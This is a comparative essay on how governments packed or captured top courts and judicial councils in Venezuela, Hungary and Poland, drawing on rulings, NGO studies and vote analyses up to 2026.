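The Tribunal also appoints and dismisses all of Venezuela's lower-court judges, through a Judicial Commission of six justices. In 2004 only 20 percent of the country's 1,732 judges had permanent posts. The rest were provisional or temporary, and the commission could dismiss them summarily. The Tribunal had suspended a programme meant to reduce the number of provisional and temporary judges. In March 2004 it fired three judges after they decided politically controversial cases.

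This arrangement was older than the 2004 law, and Chávez's allies already had a majority on the commission, but the packed Tribunal used the arrangement on a much larger scale. Luis Velázquez Alvaray, a legislator and a main sponsor of the law, received one of the new seats and then became president of the commission. Under him, the commission removed 400 judges, equal to almost a quarter of the 2004 total, and gave hundreds of others permanent posts.

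According to the government, 54 percent of judges had tenure by December 2007. This was a large improvement in judicial independence on paper, but the packed court had chosen which judges would get tenure, and tenure granted after a purge protects the results of the purge.

### How often the Tribunal ruled against the government

The packed Tribunal rarely had to defend the government's measures openly, because it could delay or avoid the cases. It left challenges to the 2004 law pending for three years, then dismissed them on the ground that the petitioners had lost interest, although they had been waiting for the court to act. It also refused to recuse three justices who owed their seats to the law, including Velázquez Alvaray. In 2007 it declined to hear objections to 69 proposed constitutional changes until after the referendum on them, with one justice, Pedro Rondón Haaz, dissenting.

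In a book published in 2014, Antonio Canova González and three other Venezuelan lawyers analysed decisions by the Supreme Tribunal's Constitutional, Political-Administrative and Electoral Chambers, which can directly review the acts of public authorities. They found no rulings against the government among 45,474 decisions over nine years, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014). In a summary for a United Nations committee, the Venezuelan group Un Estado de Derecho gives the period as 2005 to 2013 and attributes 20,798 of the decisions to the Constitutional Chamber.

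The total overstates the strength of the evidence because courts issue many procedural orders and decide many cases in which the government has no stake. The count may also miss some strong cases because people who expect to lose may not sue. The study began after the packing, so it can't show how much the court changed.

The claim of zero rulings against the government also depends on definitions. Human Rights Watch reports that in October 2005 the Tribunal stopped the attorney general from suing the newspaper *El Universal* over an editorial, and that in April 2006 it upheld the due process rights of a woman accused of perjury. Perhaps the lawyers did not count these as rulings against the government, or perhaps other chambers issued them.

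Still, an independent court would be very unlikely to produce this result. Suppose only 1,000 of the 45,474 decisions were real disputes with the government, and an independent court would side with the government in 99 percent of them. If the cases were independent of one another, the chance that the government would never lose would be 0.99^1,000, or less than one in 20,000. A few overlooked defeats would not make the court look independent either. In Epstein and Posner's data, American justices voted against the federal government more than a third of the time, though most of their cases are hard to decide.

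### Thirteen justices before a new Assembly

On 6 December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. Chávez had died in 2013, and his successor Nicolás Maduro now faced a legislature that could appoint justices without his party's votes.

The new Assembly had no vacancies to fill, because thirteen justices took early retirement and the outgoing Assembly named their successors in the last week of December 2015. Antolínez, a Venezuelan journalist, reports an accusation that another justice, Guillermo Blanco Vásquez, had pressed the thirteen to leave. The 12-year terms that began in December 2004 would have ended in December 2016, when the new Assembly would have chosen the successors. A justice who left a year early gave that choice to the outgoing Assembly. The government had used early retirements in the same way in 2010, according to *Venezuela*, a 2026 statement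 by the International Commission of Jurists, a body of judges and lawyers.

One of the new justices, Calixto Ortega, had just won a seat in the incoming Assembly for the governing party. He joined the Constitutional Chamber instead, and in 2016 he wrote at least three of the rulings that struck down Assembly laws, on the central bank, the health crisis and the national police.

The Tribunal also kept the Assembly from using its powers. The Electoral Chamber suspended the election of the deputies from Amazonas state, which deprived the opposition of its two-thirds majority. When the Assembly seated three of them anyway, the justices held it in contempt and treated its acts as void. In March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber ruled that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or choose another body to do so, while the contempt lasted. It withdrew that part of the ruling within days, after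 protests and criticism from Maduro's own attorney general, but the Assembly did not recover its powers.

The Organization of American States called the rulings "an alteration of the constitutional order" (International Commission of Jurists, 2017). The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights said that they in effect nullified the popular vote. These events closely match the union between judges and another branch that Hamilton feared. The court had formal authority over the Assembly and used it to make the Assembly's votes ineffective, so Maduro did not need to dissolve the legislature.

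Before the Assembly lost its powers, some in the opposition wanted to pack the court in turn. Caracas Chronicles' *A Note on Supreme Tribunal Reform* suggested copying the 2004 law word for word, changing only the size of the Constitutional Chamber, from seven justices to 15. All seven sitting justices were hostile, so a majority required eight new seats. Those seven could strike down the new law, which was the plan's obvious weakness, but the hope was that they would be embarrassed to reject the same text that had given the court its majority. A government that packs a court first therefore gains some protection against later attempts to pack it.

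### Shrinking the court in 2022

In late 2021 Maduro called for a "true revolution" in the justice system. In January 2022 the Assembly, which his party had controlled again since 2021, cut the Tribunal from 32 seats to 20, officially for efficiency.

The government could abolish seats on a friendly court without giving up influence because the Assembly did not wait for terms to end and chose a complete bench of 20 in April. Twelve of the 20 were already sitting justices, although Maduro had complained about the vices of the old court. Antolínez found visible ties to the governing movement among 16 of the 20, and two others came from the military justice system.

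Shrinking the Tribunal allowed the Assembly to drop as many as 20 sitting justices without accusing any of them of misconduct. It also gave the remaining justices more time in office, and according to the International Commission of Jurists, this unconstitutionally extended terms that were due to end in 2026 and 2027. In August 2024 the Tribunal endorsed Maduro's disputed re-election, which several Latin American governments and the European Union refused to accept as legitimate.

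### The order of 3 January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro and took him out of the country. The same day the Constitutional Chamber of the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. Nobody had brought a case, so the chamber relied on its power to interpret the constitution on its own initiative. It said the constitution did not provide for the situation.

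The choice was defensible, since the constitution has the vice-president cover a president's temporary absence. But the chamber expressly declined to decide whether Maduro's absence was temporary or absolute. This mattered because an absolute absence at that stage of his term would have required a presidential election within 30 days, while the vice-president may cover a temporary one for 90 days, which the Assembly can extend by another 90. Eleven months later, Rodríguez was still governing as acting president.

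Five justices signed the decision. The chamber's president, Tania D'Amelio, had been a legislator for the governing party and then a member of the electoral council before the Assembly put her on the Tribunal in 2022. Two others first joined in the last-minute appointments of December 2015. Through these two appointments, the legislature voted out in 2015 still had some influence ten years later over who would govern Venezuela.

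### Renewing the whole court

The Tribunal announced on 27 April 2026 that eight justices had asked to retire. On 9 May the Assembly, whose president is Delcy Rodríguez's brother Jorge, restored the 12 seats it had abolished in 2022.

| Change | Seats | Official reason | Seats the Assembly then filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | 20 to 32 | Workload | 17, with government allies |
| January 2022 | 32 to 20 | Efficiency | 20, including 12 with sitting justices |
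| May 2026 | 20 to 32 | Faster proceedings | None by early December |

The enlargement and the departures produced 24 vacancies: 12 new seats, eight from the April retirements, one from a justice's resignation in 2024, and three from justices who had left to become ambassadors or a minister. The governing party could have filled three quarters of the court in one round, and the Assembly set up a nominations committee to start doing so on 19 May.

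Political talks overtook that process. On 12 August the interim government, backed by the Trump administration, agreed with part of the opposition to replace the entire Tribunal, according to JURIST's *Venezuela National Assembly expands judicial nominations committee*. In September the Assembly enlarged the nominations committee from 21 members to 23, with 12 places reserved for universities, bar associations and other civil society groups and 11 held by lawmakers. Replacing every justice is also a purge, but unlike the 2004 law and the 2015 appointments, it rests on an agreement between the government and part of the opposition.

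Civil society representatives outnumber lawmakers by only 12 to 11, and the Assembly itself approved the 12 on 22 October, by a unanimous vote according to La Verdad's *AN aprueba a los 12 representantes de la sociedad civil* (2026). If the 11 lawmakers vote together, they need only one of the 12 to win.

The committee's scoring system may also favour insiders. It awards up to 100 points for education, teaching, professional career, judicial experience and an interview. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, warned on 26 November that it gives an advantage to people who have made their careers in the state, particularly in the courts. Elia (2026) reports in *La ONU alerta de sesgos al renovar el Supremo de Venezuela* that the Venezuelan organisation Acceso a la Justicia found another flaw. Candidates earn 0.8 points for each year of practice up to 15 years,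 but 15 years is the constitutional minimum. Unless the committee checks that minimum first, candidates with less than 15 years of practice could make up the missing points in other categories.

More than a thousand people applied. Elia counts 17 of the 20 current justices among them, while La Verdad's *Impugnan a 39 aspirantes que ya integraron el TSJ* (2026) says at least 16. Those 20 presumably include substitutes, since 12 seats had become vacant by May. Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) reported in August that the Tribunal was not calling up substitutes in the order required by law.

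On 2 December Acceso a la Justicia and two other groups formally objected to 39 applicants who had served on the Tribunal between 2010 and 2026. The groups linked 14 of these applicants to human rights violations and argued that reappointing the people whose record had prompted the renewal would defeat its purpose. Montero reports in *Impugnaciones y exclusiones sacuden el proceso de selección de nuevos magistrados* that the committee had rejected about 200 applications for failing to meet the requirements.

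The committee expects to send its shortlist to the citizen branch around 17 December, one of its members said in La Verdad's *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ* (2026). The Assembly then makes the final choice. According to JURIST, the constitution requires a two-thirds majority for this, though Venezuelan jurists disagreed on the point in 2004. The requirement makes little difference in the present Assembly, because the governing party and its allies hold well over two-thirds of the seats. The opposition's influence over the new court therefore depends on the August agreement and on American pressure to honour it.

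## Hungary: how one party came to fill the Constitutional Court, 2010 to 2025

In April 2010 Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's conservative party, and its small Christian Democratic ally won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. That was enough to amend or replace the constitution, pass the "cardinal" laws that organise the courts, and elect the members of the Constitutional Court. The government therefore had no need to break a supermajority rule, as Venezuela's governing coalition did when it passed its court-packing law by simple majority although the constitution required two thirds.

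Hungary's Constitutional Court annuls laws that conflict with the constitution. It is separate from the ordinary courts, which try cases and have their own supreme court. Because parliament has no second chamber, the Constitutional Court was the main check on a parliamentary majority, as Scheppele explains in *How to Evade the Constitution* (2012). In the 1990s it was one of the most powerful courts in the world.

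### Filling the court

Until 2010 the nomination rules protected the opposition. A committee with one member from each parliamentary group chose the candidates, so government and opposition had to agree on names. In June 2010 the new majority amended the constitution to make the committee's membership proportional to party strength. Electing a judge still took the votes of two thirds of Parliament, but the governing parties could now nominate and elect judges without the opposition. The dates in the table come mainly from *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary’s “One-Party Elected” Constitutional Court Judges*, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee published with two other Hungarian NGOs.

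| Date | Change | Judges the governing parties had chosen alone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Nominating committee follows party strength | 2 of 11 seats by the end of July |
| September 2011 | Five judges take office as the court grows from 11 seats to 15 | 7 of 15 |
| January 2012 | Terms go from 9 years to 12 | 7 of 15 |
| April 2013 | Two judges have retired and two new ones have replaced them | 8 of 15 |
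| December 2013 | The age limit of 70 ends | 8 of 15 |
| Late 2014 | Three more judges leave and three new ones arrive | 11 of 15 |

Four of the five judges who started in September 2011 took new seats and one filled a vacancy. Without the enlargement, the governing parties would have chosen three of eleven judges by then, instead of seven of fifteen.

The official reason for the extra seats was workload, as in the United States in 1937 and Venezuela in 2004. This was more plausible in Hungary, because the court was about to start hearing individuals' complaints against court judgments, as Szente notes in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* (2016). But a heavier caseload did not justify excluding the opposition from choosing the extra judges.

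The longer terms were an improvement in themselves, and the same reform ended re-election. Szente calls these the only positive changes. But the majority that introduced the twelve-year terms, three times as long as a parliament's, was also choosing the judges who would serve them. Parliament also took over the election of the court's president from the judges.

The two-thirds threshold held the government back for a while, because it lost its two-thirds majority in 2015 and did not regain it until 2018. From the spring of 2016 the court had only 11 judges, and its four empty seats were not filled until late that year, when LMP, a small green party, voted for the candidates. The Socialists and the far-right party Jobbik stayed away, according to Daily News Hungary's *Parliament elects 4 top court judges, new chief*. One of LMP's leaders hoped that the new judges would be independent. But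 since 2016 every member of the court has been a nominee of the governing parties, according to Szente's *Court-Packing Accomplished* (2023).

### Taking subjects away from the court

By October 2010 the governing parties had chosen only two of the court's judges. That month the court struck down a 98 percent tax on large severance payments because it applied retroactively. Parliament immediately removed most of the court's power over laws on budgets, taxes and pensions. The court could now annul such laws only for violating a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. The new constitution keeps this limit in force for as long as state debt exceeds half of GDP.

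Szente thinks this was more than revenge for the tax ruling. The government was taking over the savings in private pension funds, and a ruling against the takeover would reportedly have pushed the budget deficit to about 7 percent, although Hungary had promised the European Union 3 percent.

The majority also abolished a rule that had let anyone ask the court to review any law. After that, only the government, a quarter of the members of parliament and a few senior officials could do so. Since the opposition held at most a third of the seats, a request from its side needed the signatures of at least three quarters of its members, who came from parties as far apart as the Socialists and Jobbik.

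In March 2013 Parliament passed the Fourth Amendment, which added to the constitution several rules the court had struck down, including a narrow definition of the family and a power to punish people for sleeping rough. It also repealed the court's rulings from before 2012 and barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

These measures make the court's later record harder to interpret, though none of them is court packing. A judge who upheld one of the restored rules may have been loyal to the government or may have been applying the constitution as it then stood.

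### The purge of the ordinary courts

Since 1869, ordinary judges had been able to serve until age 70. In April 2011, days before the final vote on the new constitution, the majority added a clause that lowered the limit to the general retirement age, then about 62, from January 2012. The original bill had no such clause, and its sponsors never publicly explained the addition, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's letter to the European Commission (2011).

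The lower retirement age cut short the careers of 274 judges, about a tenth of the total. Of these, 228 left on 30 June 2012, and the other 46 were due to go by the end of the year. The purge hit senior judges hardest, because Hungarian judges are promoted as they age. Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, counts 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges, six of the 20 county court presidents and four of the five appeals court presidents among those affected. Parliament had frozen judicial appointments from June 2011 until the new rules took effect, so the outgoing leadership could not fill posts in advance.

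The power to fill them went to a new National Judicial Office. It replaced a judicial council under the Supreme Court's president and had a single head, whom Parliament elected. The first was Tünde Handó, whom Scheppele describes as a close friend of the Orbán family. A council of judges at each court recommended candidates for its vacancies, and Handó could pick any of the top three or reject them all. If she passed over the first choice, she had to report her reasons to a new council of judges, which could only advise her. She could also promote or demote sitting judges, who had no procedure for contesting her decision. Until Parliament withdrew the power in September 2013, she could also move cases from one court to another.

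### Removing the chief justice

András Baka, the Supreme Court's president, was too young for the new retirement age to affect him. Parliament had elected him in 2009 to a six-year term, after his 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights. The law required him to comment on bills that affected the courts. He called the lower retirement age humiliating and told Parliament that the powers of the planned judicial office were "unrestricted, non-transparent and uncontrollable".

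The new constitution renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, its historical name. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) records three assurances from 2011 that the change would not remove Baka as chief justice. A Fidesz legislator said in April that only the name would change. In July the government promised the Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional experts, that it would not use the transitional rules to end anyone's term unduly. In October a state secretary said that the court legislation would give no legal ground for replacing the chief justice.

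Baka criticised the court bills in Parliament on 3 November 2011. Between 19 and 23 November, legislators tabled amendments to end his term, and he lost the presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. His successor had to have served at least five years as a judge, which excluded Baka because his years in Strasbourg did not count.

The official reason for removing Baka as president of the Supreme Court was the reorganisation of the courts. But when the court was renamed the Kúria, only Baka and his vice-president, Lajos Erményi, lost their posts. All the other judges carried on there, according to Amnesty International (2021). Baka stayed as head of a civil division.

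### How the new judges ruled on the purge

More than a hundred of the retired judges complained to the Constitutional Court. On 16 July 2012, the court's *Decision 33/2012.(VII. 17.) AB* (2012) annulled the retirement rules from the day they had taken effect. The court accepted that Parliament could lower the age limit, but only gradually. It also objected that the judges' new limit came from an ordinary pension law, which set different ages for different birth years, rather than from a cardinal law.

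The fourteen participating judges split seven to seven, so under the court's rules the side of its president, Péter Paczolay, prevailed. The dissenters were six of the seven new judges whom the governing parties had chosen on their own, and Barnabás Lenkovics, who had joined the court earlier. The seventh new judge, Mihály Bihari, did not take part.

There are 3,432 ways to pick seven dissenters from fourteen judges, and only eight of them include all six new judges. If the votes were unrelated to who appointed the judges, all six would be among the seven dissenters about once in 430 cases. Coincidence is a poor explanation, but this does not show that the new judges were following orders. They may have shared the government's view of the law, which would explain both their votes and why the government chose them.

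Scheppele summarises the dissenters' four reasons. István Balsai and Egon Dienes-Oehm thought that judicial independence protects a judge's decision in a particular case but not the judge's job. Béla Pokol wanted the judges to go to the labour courts first, and István Stumpf thought the case was pointless because the judges had already lost their posts. Lenkovics, Mária Szívós and Péter Szalay argued more convincingly that the lower retirement age was also in the constitution, where the court could not review it. Scheppele concedes that they had a point, though the constitution mentioned only a "general retirement age" and gave no number.

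Enlarging the court nearly changed the result. An eleven-member court would have had the same eight older judges and three new ones, including Stumpf and Bihari. If everyone had voted the same way and Bihari had again not taken part, the retired judges would have won seven votes to three.

Two rulings on officials whom Parliament removed early allow a closer comparison of the court before and after its enlargement. In October 2010 it struck down a law that would have ended the terms of the Competition Authority's vice-presidents, because it was an individual dismissal in the form of a general law. In March 2013 it voted eight to seven to reject Erményi's complaint about losing the vice-presidency of the Supreme Court, holding that the reorganisation of the courts was a good enough reason for the removal.

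The governing parties alone had chosen six of the eight judges, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Third party intervention concerning the case Baka v. Hungary* (2013). One of the six, László Salamon, had joined the court less than a month earlier. As a member of parliament, he had voted for the law that removed Erményi, and he now voted to uphold it. The margin was one vote, so his appointment may have decided the case.

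### Why the judges won and mostly did not return

The court could have suspended the law as soon as the first complaints arrived in January 2012, but it took six months to rule, and by then 228 judges had left. President János Áder had signed the dismissals of the other 46 on 6 July, ten days before the ruling. The court annulled the law but said that the annulment did not by itself restore anyone to office.

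Restoring the judges was therefore up to other officials. Áder refused to withdraw his dismissals. Handó told the retired judges to sue in the labour courts, but promised their replacements that they would keep their posts whatever the courts decided. Orbán summed up the government's position as "the system remains".

The labour courts ruled for the judges who had been forced into retirement. Scheppele had feared that these courts would side with the government, because Handó could transfer their judges to worse jobs without giving a reason. D&T's *Judge reinstated after forced into retirement* (2012) reports that one labour court restored a judge to her post as early as August 2012. By Halmai's account, all 164 judges who sued won. Yet only 56 asked for their jobs back and got them, about a fifth of the 274 whom the purge affected.

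One reason so few judges returned is a law that Parliament passed in March 2013, after the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that Hungary's lower age limit for judges was age discrimination. The government had argued that the limit would bring judges into line with the rest of the public sector and open careers to younger lawyers. The court accepted both aims as legitimate but found the change too abrupt. It did not address judicial independence, so Hungary could comply by phasing the change in more slowly and compensating the judges. The 2013 law lowered the age limit gradually to 65 by 2023 and offered the dismissed judges reinstatement, a stand-by post or a year's salary.

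Judges who had led a court could return to that position only if it was still vacant, and in most cases it had been filled. The government had earlier told the Court of Justice that hiring new judges would not affect reinstatement. A former court president past pension age may well have preferred a year's salary to working under a replacement. The European Commission closed its case in November 2013.

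A large group of judges and prosecutors also complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court declared the remaining complaints inadmissible in *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018), more than six years after the first applications. Of the applicants who had not withdrawn, 52 had taken the year's salary and 28 had chosen reinstatement.

Baka won his own case at the European Court of Human Rights. Its Grand Chamber ruled in June 2016 that his removal had breached his freedom of expression and that Hungary had wrongly denied him a chance to challenge it before a court. It awarded him 70,000 euros in damages and 30,000 for legal costs, according to XpatLoop's *ECTHR Upholds Ruling Against Hungary In Former Top Judge’s Case* (2016). But it had no power to reinstate him, and his term would already have ended a year before the ruling.

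### Two studies of the judges' votes

Szente examined all 37 divided rulings that the full Constitutional Court issued on the new majority's measures between 2010 and 2014. He scored each judge's position as 1 if it favoured the government and 0 if it did not. The figures below average his scores for individual judges.

| Judges | Average share of pro-government positions |
|---|---|
| Eight chosen by the governing parties alone, without Bihari | 81% |
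| Three earlier nominees of the right | 53% |
| Paczolay, a compromise candidate | 43% |
| Four nominees of the left | 15% |

The left's nominees were about as partisan as the new judges, in the opposite direction. The old nomination rule had therefore balanced the court without making its judges neutral. When the government changed in 2010, the court had four nominees from each side and one compromise candidate. The rule may also have led to more moderate judges, since the right's earlier nominees, whom the opposition had to accept, supported the government much less often than the new judges did. However, that comparison rests on only three judges, one of whom, Lenkovics, scored 78 percent.

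Bihari is missing from the first row because the Socialists originally nominated him in 1999 and he favoured the government in only a quarter of his cases. Stumpf had been a minister in Orbán's first government but scored 45 percent. Balsai, who went straight from Fidesz's parliamentary group to the court, scored 97 percent.

The court does not publish its votes, so Szente had to treat a judge who wrote no dissent as agreeing with the majority. He also reclassified some cases after reading the opinions, so the results depend partly on his judgment. He left out unanimous rulings, which exaggerates the disagreement, but there were only nine in the period, and including them hardly changes the new judges' scores. Szente attributes the pattern to shared political views, but gratitude or pressure could produce the same figures.

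The three Hungarian NGOs asked whether the court's decisions changed once the new judges had a majority. They selected 23 important cases from 2011 to 2014 and judged whether each outcome served the government's probable interests. None of the ten decisions before April 2013 served those interests, but ten of the thirteen afterwards did. Six of the eight judges they examined took the government's side in more than 80 percent of their cases.

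The change is striking, but the NGOs chose the cases themselves. They left out the Erményi ruling, which the court decided in the government's favor in March 2013, before the new judges had a majority. Including it would make the earlier figure one of eleven. The later cases also came after the Fourth Amendment, which had made some of them harder to win before any court. The two studies confirm each other less than they seem to, because they cover many of the same rulings and both infer votes from dissents.

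Even after April 2013, the Hungarian court decided three of the NGOs' thirteen cases against the government, while the four Venezuelan lawyers found no such ruling among more than 45,000 decisions. In Szente's later account, the Hungarian court became more deferential as the remaining older judges left, and it learned to avoid awkward cases. One concerned a law that imposed impractical conditions on Central European University, which the financier George Soros had founded. Szente considers the law clearly unconstitutional, but the court, by then captured, did not rule on it.

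### The electoral mandate

The government's defence is that it followed the rules. Voters gave it two thirds of the seats, and the old constitution allowed two thirds of Parliament to change everything. Balsai argued in his 2012 dissent that power belongs to the people, who exercise it through their representatives, so the court should not twist the constitution's meaning to defeat a law that a freely elected parliament had passed. Some of the changes also have respectable precedents in Germany, where politicians choose the constitutional court's president and individuals can bring complaints. And the court did rule against the government on the retirement age, which, as Scheppele observed at the time, let Orbán say he had an independent court.

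Szente replies that the two-thirds rule existed to make government and opposition compromise, but it stopped doing so when a disproportionate electoral system gave one side two thirds of the seats. A new constitution had not been a prominent issue in the 2010 campaign, so the mandate to write one was weak. The majority's mandate also lasted only four years, while the judges' terms ran for twelve. A later majority of the same size could use the same power, and the Seventeenth Amendment of 2026 also needed two thirds.

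The dispute over the ordinary courts continued long after the purge. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, lists as a later step the appointment of a head of the judiciary whom the judges' own council had rejected. The government says the judiciary is in its best shape, while critics call it captured. Vincze (2024), in *Schrödinger's Judiciary*, argues that both can be true, because a few trusted people in managerial posts can use small loopholes to rig a system whose formal rules look sound.

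## Poland: the disputed Tribunal and the council that selects judges, 2015 to 2023

In October 2015 Law and Justice, a Polish national-conservative party, won a majority in the Senate and just over half the seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. President Andrzej Duda, who had taken office in August, came from the same camp. The party never had the two-thirds majority that let Hungary's governing parties rewrite their constitution, but it and Duda could enact any ordinary law, as long as the Constitutional Tribunal did not annul it.

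The Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects individually for a single nine-year term. A governing party with a majority in the Sejm can fill a seat without anyone else's consent, but only once it falls vacant. This wait is the safeguard, because it normally means that two or three successive parliaments have chosen the sitting judges.

### Ten judges for five seats

Five Tribunal judges' terms were due to end late in 2015, three on 6 November and the others on 2 and 8 December. In June the outgoing majority, led by the liberal-centrist Civic Platform, passed a law that allowed it to nominate successors for all five. It elected them on 8 October, at the old Sejm's last session, 17 days before the general election. According to XYZ's *ECJ ruling*, a Polish news report, the majority justified filling the two December seats as a precaution in case the new parliament acted too late.

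Duda swore in none of the five judges elected in October. The new Sejm first met on 12 November, and on 25 November it declared that their elections had no legal effect, without citing a legal basis. On 2 December it elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them that night. The Tribunal was due to rule on the matter the next day (European Court of Human Rights, *Xero Flor v. Poland*, 2021).

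On 3 December the Tribunal held that whichever Sejm is in office on the day a seat falls vacant has the right to fill it. The old Sejm's term had ended on 11 November, so it could fill the three seats that fell vacant in November but not the two that fell vacant in December.

| Seats | Elected in October | Elected in December | Valid election on the Tribunal's reasoning | Who took the seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
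| Three, vacant from 6 November 2015 | Three judges | Three rivals | October | The December rivals, a year later |
| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December 2015 | Two judges | Two rivals | December | The December judges, in January 2016 |

The Tribunal also held that the president must immediately swear in anyone the Sejm has validly elected. If he could refuse, he would share in choosing the judges, a power the constitution does not give him. Duda's office replied that he could not swear in the October judges because he had already sworn in five others.

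### Law and Justice's case

*The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Romanowski, gives the fullest version of the party's argument. Marcin Romanowski was a deputy justice minister in the party's government, and the paper is a polemic against "globalist" elites, but some of its points are good. Civic Platform rushed the law through after losing the presidency and used it to elect judges at the last possible session. The five departing judges had been elected during an earlier period of conservative rule, while left-wing and liberal majorities had chosen the other ten. If all five October elections had stood, the new government's opponents would have chosen every judge on the Tribunal.

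The Tribunal accepted this complaint for the two seats due to fall vacant in December. The judges reasoned that if a parliament could fill a seat that falls vacant after its own term, it could also fill seats that fall vacant years later, which would be "a dangerous precedent".

For the other three seats, Kida and Romanowski rely on the principle of discontinuity, under which business that a parliament leaves unfinished lapses when its term ends. They argue that a judge's election is complete only with the oath, so the new Sejm could start again. But the Tribunal had held that the Sejm's vote completes the election and that no later Sejm can revoke it. On their view, the elections were unfinished only because Duda had withheld the oath. If that were enough to cancel them, any president could block judges by withholding the oath until the next parliament.

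Kida and Romanowski say that Duda held back because of doubts about the June law. Law and Justice deputies had challenged it before the Tribunal on 23 October, but they withdrew the challenge on 10 November, after winning the election. Civic Platform deputies then filed the same challenge to their own side's law, and Duda swore in the rival judges without waiting for the result.

The paper's argument about what the December rulings decided is stronger. Those rulings concerned clauses in statutes, and in January 2016 the Tribunal said it had no power to review the Sejm's votes electing particular judges. The statement that the three October judges were validly elected appears in the reasoning of the 3 December ruling, and Kida and Romanowski argue that only the formal verdict binds. Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the Polish judge in the *Xero Flor* case, took the same view of what binds. He still agreed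 that a Tribunal panel including one of the rival judges was not a lawful court, because no rule of Polish law lets the Sejm cancel a judge's election.

Kida and Romanowski add that Duda could have convened the new Sejm as early as 26 October, which would have let it fill all five seats. He chose 12 November, six days after three of the terms had ended. The date was his to choose, though it does seem arbitrary that three nine-year terms should depend on it.

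### Slowing the Tribunal, then taking it over

Even with all five December judges, the new majority had chosen only a third of the Tribunal. Had it respected the rulings, it would have filled only two seats and needed six more vacancies to reach eight of the fifteen. Taking the three disputed seats reduced that to three vacancies. While it waited for them, it could make the Tribunal harder to use.

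A law of 22 December 2015, which took effect six days later, required at least 13 judges to sit in most cases about the constitutionality of statutes. Rulings in those cases now needed a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. The law also made the Tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived, so a challenge to a new law would wait behind every older case.

Andrzej Rzepliński, the Tribunal's president, had admitted the two validly elected December judges but turned the other three away, which left twelve judges. They could not reach the new quorum of 13 unless Rzepliński seated one of the disputed three or Duda swore in one of the October judges. The Venice Commission (2016) noted that a Tribunal that was not fully composed could not meet this quorum. If Rzepliński had given in and seated all three, the two-thirds rule would have required ten of fifteen votes to strike down a law. Earlier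 parliaments had chosen exactly ten of the judges, so the next vacancy among them would have left them one vote short.

On 9 March 2016 the twelve judges struck down the whole law. They declined to follow its procedural rules in that case, because the same provisions could not be both the basis of a ruling and its subject. If they had obeyed the quorum rule, they could not have reviewed the law at all. The prime minister, Beata Szydło, refused to publish the judgment, although the constitution requires immediate publication. Because a ruling takes effect only once it appears in the official journal, the government could block rulings against it by not publishing them. The judgment finally appeared in June 2018, with a note saying that the Tribunal had breached the rules of procedure and that the law was no longer in force.

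A second law, passed in July 2016, lowered the quorum to 11 (Venice Commission, October 2016). It also required the Tribunal's president to assign cases to every judge whom Duda had sworn in. The Tribunal struck down that requirement in August, reasoning that the three seats had not been vacant when the new Sejm filled them. Szydło did not publish this ruling either.

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. By then parliament had created the post of acting president, whose holder had to assign cases to all sworn-in judges. On 20 December Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska acting president. She was one of the two judges validly elected in December 2015. That day she admitted the three disputed judges, whom Polskie Radio's *EU court rules Poland's Constitutional Tribunal lacks independence* (2025) names as Henryk Cioch, Lech Morawski and Mariusz Muszyński.

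The judges then had to nominate candidates for permanent president. They were notified of the meeting only on the day it took place, and one of the 15 was absent. Eight of the 14 present refused to vote and asked for a postponement, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025). That left six to vote, including the disputed judges. The constitution required a candidate to have the support of a majority, but Duda appointed Przyłębska without it.

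Wójcik (2025) explains in *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair* that a 2016 law gave the Tribunal's president control over which judges hear each case. Three reliable judges are a majority on a panel of five, so a president could get the desired result even while the full court was still divided. In October 2017 a panel of five upheld, by four votes to one, the law that had brought the disputed judges onto the bench. Muszyński presided and Cioch was a member.

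Law and Justice took three seats on the Tribunal by withholding one set of oaths and administering another. Szczerbiak (2026) describes in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* how the Sejm gradually filled the other seats with the new majority's nominees as terms ended. The Tribunal stayed at 15 seats throughout, so this was not court packing in the usual sense.

### The council that selects judges

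A captured Tribunal could protect the government's laws, but it did not decide who sat in the ordinary courts. That depended on the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates to the president for every level from the district courts to the Supreme Court. It is a judicial council, a body that selects or proposes judges and is supposed to insulate the courts from politicians.

The Council has 25 members. Two are the heads of the Supreme Court and the Supreme Administrative Court. Eight are politicians or chosen by politicians: the justice minister, a presidential appointee, four members of the Sejm and two senators. The remaining 15 are judges. Other judges elected them until a law of December 2017 gave that power to the Sejm, which already chose four of the Council's members. The law raised the number of seats held or filled by politicians from eight to 23, and the Sejm's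 majority could decide most of them alone.

The law was one of 13 in two years that Frans Timmermans, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said endangered judicial independence or the separation of powers. *Opening remarks of First Vice-President Frans Timmermans* (Timmermans, 2017) lists the ordinary courts, the prosecution service and the judges' training school among the bodies affected.

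Law and Justice defended the change by pointing to Germany and Spain, where legislatures also help choose the people who recommend judges, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules flaws in appointment do not automatically disqualify Polish* (2026). Duda and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, have also argued that the Polish constitution leaves the method of election to parliament. The comparison with Spain omits that its parliament elects the council by a three-fifths majority, which usually forces the large parties to agree, whereas Law and Justice could elect all 15 judges on Poland's council by itself.

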